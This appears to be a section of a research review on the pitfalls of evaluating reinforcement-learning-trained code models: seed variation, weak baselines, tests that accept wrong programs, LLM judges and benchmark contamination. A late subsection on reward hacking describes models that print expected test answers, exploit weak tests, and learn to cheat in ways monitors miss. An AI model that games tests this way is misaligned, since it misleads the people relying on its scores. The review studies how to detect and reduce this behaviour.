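Choosing the best result on the test set causes a similar bias. If a researcher tests eight equally good checkpoints or settings, their scores will still vary by chance, and the highest of eight normally distributed scores is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. With the 0.6-point variation between KTO seeds on LiveCodeBench, picking the highest score adds about 0.9 points. Nechnech and colleagues tested eight versions of their method on the benchmarks they used for their main results, and the default was best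 or joint best on both hard ones. If those tests guided the choice of default, part of its lead over KTO (1.1 points on LiveCodeBench) could come from selection.

Researchers can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on separate validation problems, as Xu and colleagues did for PPO, or by averaging neighbouring checkpoints instead of picking one. Wang compared two training runs from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified. The difference was 1.7 standard errors with one prediction per issue, and 3.5 when Wang averaged the predictions over five consecutive checkpoints. Averaging a set of evaluations can therefore make a comparison more precise, while taking the highest can make it more biased.

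### Test conditions and weak baselines

A score also depends on how the researchers run the model. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured this for small models on competition mathematics. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, changing only the random seed for sampling moved scores by up to 15 points, and so did changing the temperature. Running the same model on different hardware moved them by up to 8 points. One model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another. Instruction-tuned models did worse without the prompt format they had been trained on.

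These effects matter more when they differ between models. Reinforcement learning often concentrates probability on fewer answers, so a high temperature may hurt the starting model more than the trained one. Some of the apparent gain would then disappear if the starting model ran at a lower temperature. A prompt in the wrong format also inflates the apparent gain if the model learns to handle that format during training. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature separately for each model, then keeping it fixed across tasks.

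In a retest of several published models under common conditions, the three Open-RS models, for which large gains from reinforcement learning had been reported, scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for their starting model. Of the models trained by reinforcement learning from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across benchmarks, reaching 37.0% on AIME 2024. Models trained on a stronger model's reasoning held up better, but they had different starting points and training data, so the comparison does not show which source of data is better.

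A gain that is not statistically significant may still be real. STILL-3, another of the retested models, scored 6.0 points higher than its starting model on AIME 2024, a difference of about two questions out of 30. A benchmark with so few questions can neither confirm nor rule out a gain of that size.

Weak baselines are common in well-known work too. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most gave the starting model a much lower score than its developers had published. The safest approach is to run the starting and trained models in the same set-up and check the starting model's score against the published one. Ritter and colleagues could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score, so OAPL's tie with it remains in some doubt.

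### Unequal budgets

Two methods tested on the same benchmark can differ in how much training they received. Nechnech and colleagues trained Target-DPO on its own 59,000 preference pairs, while their method used at most 11,440 programs. At 16 examples per update, that is about 3,700 updates for Target-DPO and at most 715 for their method. They present the smaller number as an advantage, and it does show that their method needed less data. But the comparison cannot show which loss is better, because the two datasets also covered different problems and came from different authors.

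DeepSeek-Coder's 6,573 programs could form at most 3,286 pairs, so the DPO baseline made at most half as many updates as KTO. It also ran at half the learning rate. DPO's slightly lower scores may be partly due to less training.

A comparison between training on a model's own programs and training on another model's can use equal numbers of programs, to show which source is better to learn from, or equal computation, to show which is the better use of money. Sampling a model's own programs can add only a modest amount of computation if it is done once. Nechnech and colleagues used about 78 hours of processor time to prepare data for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Sampling eight programs per problem took 11 of those hours. Rewriting the reference solutions took 24 and making the function tests took 43, and other models could reuse both. Online training needs much more computation because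 sampling continues throughout training, so an equal-computation test should let the other method use the same amount on extra programs or extra passes over its data.

A comparison between two methods also depends on how much each is tuned. If one is tried with five learning rates and the other with one, the first has more chances of getting a good setting, even if all the choices are made using validation problems.

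### A fair comparison of own and others' programs

A fair test would start from one model, one set of problems and one set of tests. The model and an outside source would each write the same number of programs per problem. To isolate the effect of who wrote the programs, researchers would keep only problems for which each source produced both passing and failing programs, and take equal numbers of each.

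They could then build four training sets by pairing passing programs from either source with failing programs from either source. This would show whether authorship matters more for the passing programs or the failing ones. The two mixed sets would also test a suspicion from the APPS experiments that a model trained on mixed pairs learns to recognise the author instead of the mistake.

Matching the problems in this way leaves out the hardest ones. A second comparison should therefore let each source keep every problem it can supply programs for, with total computation held equal. Any difference between the two comparisons would suggest how much an outside source gains from covering more problems.

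Each training set should get the same small learning-rate search on validation problems and a rule, fixed in advance, for choosing the checkpoint. It should also get several full runs, with newly sampled programs for each run, because changing only the training seed leaves out the variation between samples. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.6 points, five runs per set give a standard error of about 0.4 points for the difference between two sets. Sampling new programs would probably increase that deviation, so five runs is a minimum.

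The full LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench collections together have 2,195 problems, enough for the final test to detect a 2-point gain if the two models' results differ on 10% of problems. The models should write several programs for each problem, and the analysis should compare success rates problem by problem and account for variation between runs. The researchers should name the main measure beforehand, and pass@1 is the most natural choice. Coverage needs a separate test, in which the models write hundreds of programs for each hard problem and the researchers count the problems lost as well as those gained.

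The first comparison would take 32 training runs, 12 to try three learning rates on each of the four training sets and 20 for five final runs on each set. Nechnech and colleagues ran all their experiments on two graphics processors with 24 gigabytes of memory each, so a university group could run a test with models of the size they used.

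## Tests that accept wrong programs, and problems seen before

More problems and repeated runs reduce chance variation, but they don't correct a test suite that accepts wrong programs. A program that passes its tests without solving the problem is a false pass. In training, a false pass trains the policy to write more programs with the same fault, and in a benchmark it raises the score. Scores also rise without any gain in programming skill when the model's training data included the benchmark's problems.

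### A small error rate on a hard problem

Suppose a policy solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, and the tests accept 1% of wrong programs. Out of 100,000 programs, 100 correct ones and 999 wrong ones pass. The table compares this policy with a stronger model that solves the same problem once in five tries.

| | Policy | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, out of 100,000 | 100 | 20,000 |
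| Wrong programs that pass | 999 | 800 |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 91% | 4% |
| pass@1, true and measured | 0.1% and 1.1% | 20.0% and 20.8% |
| pass@100, true and measured | 10% and 67% | both nearly 100% |

On the problems the policy has most to learn from, a preference pair built from its own programs would usually rank one wrong program above another. The labels on its programs are therefore least reliable for these problems. This is a second reason to use outside programs for them, besides the solutions those programs supply.

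False passes barely change pass@1 but can greatly inflate pass@100, by an amount that depends on how they are spread across problems. Suppose 0.1% of a model's programs for each problem in a benchmark are correct, so that true pass@100 is about 10%. If the tests for every problem accepted 1% of wrong programs, measured pass@100 would be about 67%. If the tests for one problem in ten accepted 10% of wrong programs and the rest accepted none, the overall rate would still be 1%, but measured pass@100 would be about 19%.

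If 0.1% of wrong programs pass the tests, a problem that the model cannot solve has a 64% chance of counting as solved after 1,024 attempts. In the dispute over coverage, weak tests could therefore explain part of the starting model's lead at large k, because it tends to write more varied wrong programs than a trained model and so may get more false passes. Researchers could check this by running the passing programs for rarely solved problems against a second, stronger set of tests.

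### How often benchmark tests accept wrong programs

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests to the same problems, which allows a direct estimate. Nechnech and colleagues report scores for three models before training, which the table converts into numbers of programs.

| Model | HumanEval: passed original tests | Of these, failed added tests | MBPP: passed original tests | Of these, failed added tests |
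|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 113 | 14 | 251 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 141 | 10 | 280 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 131 | 14 | 282 | 40 |

If the extended tests are right, the original ones accepted between 22% and 32% of all wrong programs. That is enough to change which method looks better. After training with Target-DPO, the smallest Qwen model solved one fewer HumanEval problem than before under the original tests, but four more under the extended ones.

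Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-CodeTest*, compared test suites for CodeContests problems. They sampled eight programs per problem from each of three DeepSeek models and counted a program as correct if it passed every available test, including their own. The table gives the percentage of wrong programs that each suite rejected.

| Test suite | 7B model distilled from R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Average |
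|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, public tests | 64.9 | 47.9 | 28.7 | 47.2 |
| CodeContests, generated tests | 89.3 | 84.6 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Klear-CodeTest | 90.7 | 88.3 | 84.3 | 87.8 |

(By this definition, every suite should accept all the correct programs, yet Fu and colleagues report that the suites accepted only 72% to 91% of them. The percentages are therefore only a rough guide.)

Every suite caught a smaller share of R1's wrong programs than of the small model's, probably because a stronger model makes subtler mistakes. This weakens the earlier argument for outside programs. The generated CodeContests tests would accept 21% of the wrong programs from a source like R1. If that source solved a problem once in five tries, only 54% of its passing programs would be correct. But the small model would still do far worse. If it solved the problem once in 1,000 tries, fewer than 1% of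 its passing programs would be correct.

The software that runs the tests also affects the labels. Fu and colleagues ran existing Python solutions to 8,234 CodeContests problems in two sandboxes, which are programs that run untrusted code in isolation. Solutions to 6,851 problems passed the public tests in one sandbox, and solutions to 7,058 problems passed in the other. Presumably, some of the programs that failed were correct but ran out of time or memory.

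### Tests written by a language model

PLUM has GPT-4 write a reference solution and tests for each question, and drops the tests if the solution fails them. Zhang and colleagues report that this filter kept 64% of responses for OSS-Instruct, 46% for ShareGPT (a collection of chatbot conversations) and 42% for Evol-Instruct. The filter cannot catch a mistake that the solution and the tests share. For example, a request to remove duplicates from a list could mean keeping one copy of each repeated value or dropping repeated values altogether. If GPT-4 chose the wrong meaning for both the solution and the tests, they would agree and every label for that question would be unreliable.

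Nechnech and colleagues counted between 1,194 and 1,428 conflicts per model, in which a program passed the full suite but a function in it failed its own tests. They don't make clear whether they counted programs or functions. If they counted programs, at least 28% of DeepSeek-Coder's passing programs contained such a function, since at most 5,018 of its programs passed.

The task-scheduling mistake mentioned earlier was one of these conflicts. Identical tasks must be a minimum distance apart, and the answer is the larger of the number of tasks and a bound based on the most frequent ones. The model's function left out the number of tasks. Suppose the tasks are A, A, B, B, C and C, with at least one slot between identical tasks. The frequency bound is 5, but six tasks need six slots, as in the order A, B, C, A, B, C.

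Not every conflict is a false pass, because the function tests deliberately include awkward inputs such as empty lists, and a function may fail on one that the rest of the program never gives it.

The function tests have gaps as well. In a problem about pairing left and right shoes, the only remaining test for the main function used an empty list, and the function passed although the program was wrong. To measure such gaps, Nechnech and colleagues made small changes to 11,705 reference functions, such as flipping a comparison or altering a constant. The tests rejected 25,880 of the 27,958 changed versions, or 92.6%. Some of the versions that passed may still have been correct, but a model's own mistakes may be harder to detect than these changes, and the audit left out functions that had no valid test.

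### Running the tests or asking a language model

Nechnech and colleagues also tried replacing execution with a judge, GPT-5.4 mini, which read each function and its tests and predicted whether the function would pass. On 88,469 functions, it correctly predicted 94.1% of the failures but only 52.2% of the passes. In the training data for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, about five functions passed for every two that failed. At that ratio, 56% of the functions the judge marked as failing would have passed.

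The model solved 14 tasks on BigCodeBench Hard after training on the judge's labels, compared with 19 after training on execution results and 15 before training. On LiveCodeBench, it solved 30 problems with the judge's labels and 34 with execution results. These are single runs, but the lower scores make sense because the judge's labels penalised many correct functions.

The comparison's design favours execution, since the judge had to predict the test results. It didn't measure whether a judge could find mistakes that the tests miss. A judge might be useful as a second check on programs that pass, if it rejected fewer correct ones.

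### Training with more reliable labels

A policy can write both its programs and the tests that check them, but then both may be wrong. *DSTC* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined a dataset of programs that StarCoder2, a 15-billion-parameter model, had written and checked with its own tests. A much larger DeepSeek model classified only 48% of the programs as correct.

Their method runs every program for a problem against every test. Suppose the model writes three programs, each with one test of the same number:

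| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | pass | pass | fail |
| Program 2 | pass | fail | fail |
| Program 3 | fail | fail | pass |

If each program were run only against its own test, programs 1 and 3 would count as correct. DSTC chooses program 1 as the preferred program because it passes the most tests, and joins it to test 2, the hardest test it passes. For the rejected side, DSTC takes test 1, the easiest test that at least one program fails, and joins it to program 3, which fails it. Program 3 is therefore no longer judged only by its own test, which may share its mistake.

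Each response consists of a program, a sentence stating that the code should satisfy the test, and the test. That sentence is true of the preferred response and false of the rejected one, even if the test misrepresents the problem, so a pair can have a valid order without a perfect test.

The share of pairs with a correct preferred program and a wrong rejected one rose from 26.2% to 36.9%, measured with tests from the larger model. The reported figures imply that the share in the wrong order fell from about 4% to 2%. Both programs were still wrong in nearly half of the DSTC pairs.

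The table gives pass@1 for StarCoder2 after training. BigCodeBench Hard here uses the version with plain-language instructions.

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0 | 75.2 | 12.2 |
| DPO | 70.1 | 76.9 | 12.2 |
| DPO with DSTC | 74.4 | 76.4 | 12.8 |
| KTO | 62.8 | 74.9 | 8.1 |
| KTO with DSTC | 73.8 | 75.9 | 14.2 |

The model solved 15 fewer HumanEval problems after ordinary KTO, but three more after KTO with DSTC. It trained on its own programs in both cases, so on-policy data did not protect it from poor labels. DSTC helped less consistently with DPO, where the ordinary version did slightly better on MBPP.

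Better tests can also come from known solutions. For Klear-CodeTest, a language model writes code that generates 80 ordinary inputs and 20 extreme ones for each problem. Fu and colleagues run two known solutions on every input and keep only the inputs on which they agree. This removes many invalid inputs, but it doesn't work for problems with several valid answers, which make up about a quarter of those on Codeforces and need a separate checking program. In a sample of 700, a language model wrote a valid checker for 334, and a second review raised this to 426.

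Fu and colleagues tested whether the choice of tests affects training by training Qwen3-4B twice with a variant of GRPO, each time using 3,000 problems and 16 tests per problem. Its LiveCodeBench score rose from 54.1% to 57.3% with tests from TACO and to 59.1% with their own tests. The gains were 2.8 and 5.4 points respectively on medium problems, and 4.5 and 6.0 on hard ones. These results fit the claim that better tests help, but a 1.8-point overall lead is small given only one run with each set of tests. The training problems may also have differed between runs, because the researchers selected them separately using each set of tests.

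### Programs that exploit the tests

A model can at first pass a test with a wrong program by accident, then learn to do so regularly. Reward hacking means scoring highly without solving a task in the intended way. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that developers have documented it in recent frontier models. In code, the simplest form is a program that prints the expected answer to a test. Fu and colleagues excluded training problems whose only public test also appeared in the problem statement, because a model could exploit that test.

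Online training is good at finding both solutions and such shortcuts because it reinforces programs that pass the tests. If a policy writes a shortcut once in 1,000 programs and the program passes, the update makes the shortcut more likely, and later batches contain more examples to reward. The runs by Li, Liu and colleagues used 1,024 programs for each of 768 updates, so a policy would write the shortcut nearly 800 times even if the shortcut never became more likely. At the same rate, a fixed dataset with eight programs for each of 5,000 problems would contain about 40 examples. Training on them could still spread the shortcut, but it would not reward new shortcuts that the policy developed.

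*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this kind of change with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average value is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 if a program has the trait and 0 if not, w is the factor by which training multiplies the program's weight, and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose 2% of programs use a shortcut and half of those pass the tests, compared with 10% of the others. If one round of training doubles the weight of every passing program, the shortcut's share rises to 2.7%. The paper's small GRPO experiment confirmed that traits correlated with reward became more common even when the reward function ignored them. A trait that none of the available actions had could not become more or less common. Training can therefore reinforce a shortcut only after it appears in the samples, and online training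 keeps producing new samples in which it might appear.

Partial credit can reward shortcuts before any program passes every test. Li, Liu and colleagues studied 392 problems for which no sampled program was fully correct. On 318 of them, some programs needed only small repairs, while others used an unsuitable algorithm, were too slow or fitted only the tests. On 116 of the 318, a program of the second kind passed more tests than any that needed only small repairs. In one case, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, while a program closer to the right solution passed none.

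A fixed dataset can contain reward hacking from the models that produced it, and a student trained by ordinary imitation could learn the same behaviour. Cloud (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-32B on frontier-model transcripts that contained reward hacking. The method, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from flagged examples to a separate set of weights, which the researchers remove after training. Hu and colleagues explain that penalising flagged examples can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Their own tests of GRAFT used small models and simple monitors.

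Researchers are still working out when isolated shortcuts grow into a general tendency to pursue reward. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes this more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, December 2026) introduced a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Experiments by Apollo and OpenAI had found signs of reward-seeking, but vigji could not reproduce the effect with Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026). None of this work compares a policy's own programs with another model's, so it supports the mechanism more than any estimate of how large the effect is in code generation.

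### Problems seen before

If a benchmark's problems were in a model's training data, the model may recall a solution instead of working one out. This raises the score both before and after further training, but not necessarily by the same amount. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 200 problems have leaked. Further training raises the success rate on these from 30% to 90%, because the model reproduces partly memorised solutions more reliably, and raises the rate on the other 180 from 20% to 22%. The measured gain is 7.8 points, although the gain on the problems that had not leaked is only 2.

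Leakage can also distort a comparison between sources of programs. Two copies of the same starting model contain the same memorised solutions, so a leak affects both at first. But programs from another model can include solutions that were not in the policy's training data, especially if the other model was trained on more recent data. Some of the benefit of outside programs could come from these leaked answers.

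A common safeguard is to split problems by date. Li, Liu and colleagues trained on the 880 LiveCodeBench problems in release 5, which run to 4 January 2025, and tested on the 175 added in release 6, which run to April 2025. They also used separate training and test problems from LeetCode. With GRPO and all-or-nothing rewards, pass@1 on the 175 newer LiveCodeBench problems was 37.7% for Qwen3-4B, 33.5% for the 7-billion-parameter distillation of R1 and 20.7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

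This split keeps the test problems out of the reinforcement learning stage, but to ensure the starting model hasn't seen them before, its earlier training data must also predate them. DeepSeek released its R1 distillations in January 2025, before most of the test problems appeared. Qwen3 came out in late April 2025, so the dates alone don't rule out that it had seen some of them.

Newer problems may be harder, so a lower score on them does not prove leakage. A model whose training data predates both sets can help separate the two explanations. If it scores 40% on the older problems and 35% on the newer ones, the newer set is probably somewhat harder. If a second model, whose training data could include only the older set, drops from 60% to 45%, the extra 10 points suggest leakage, though the newer problems could instead be relatively harder for that model. A comparison between a policy's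 own programs and another model's should use test problems newer than both models' training data.
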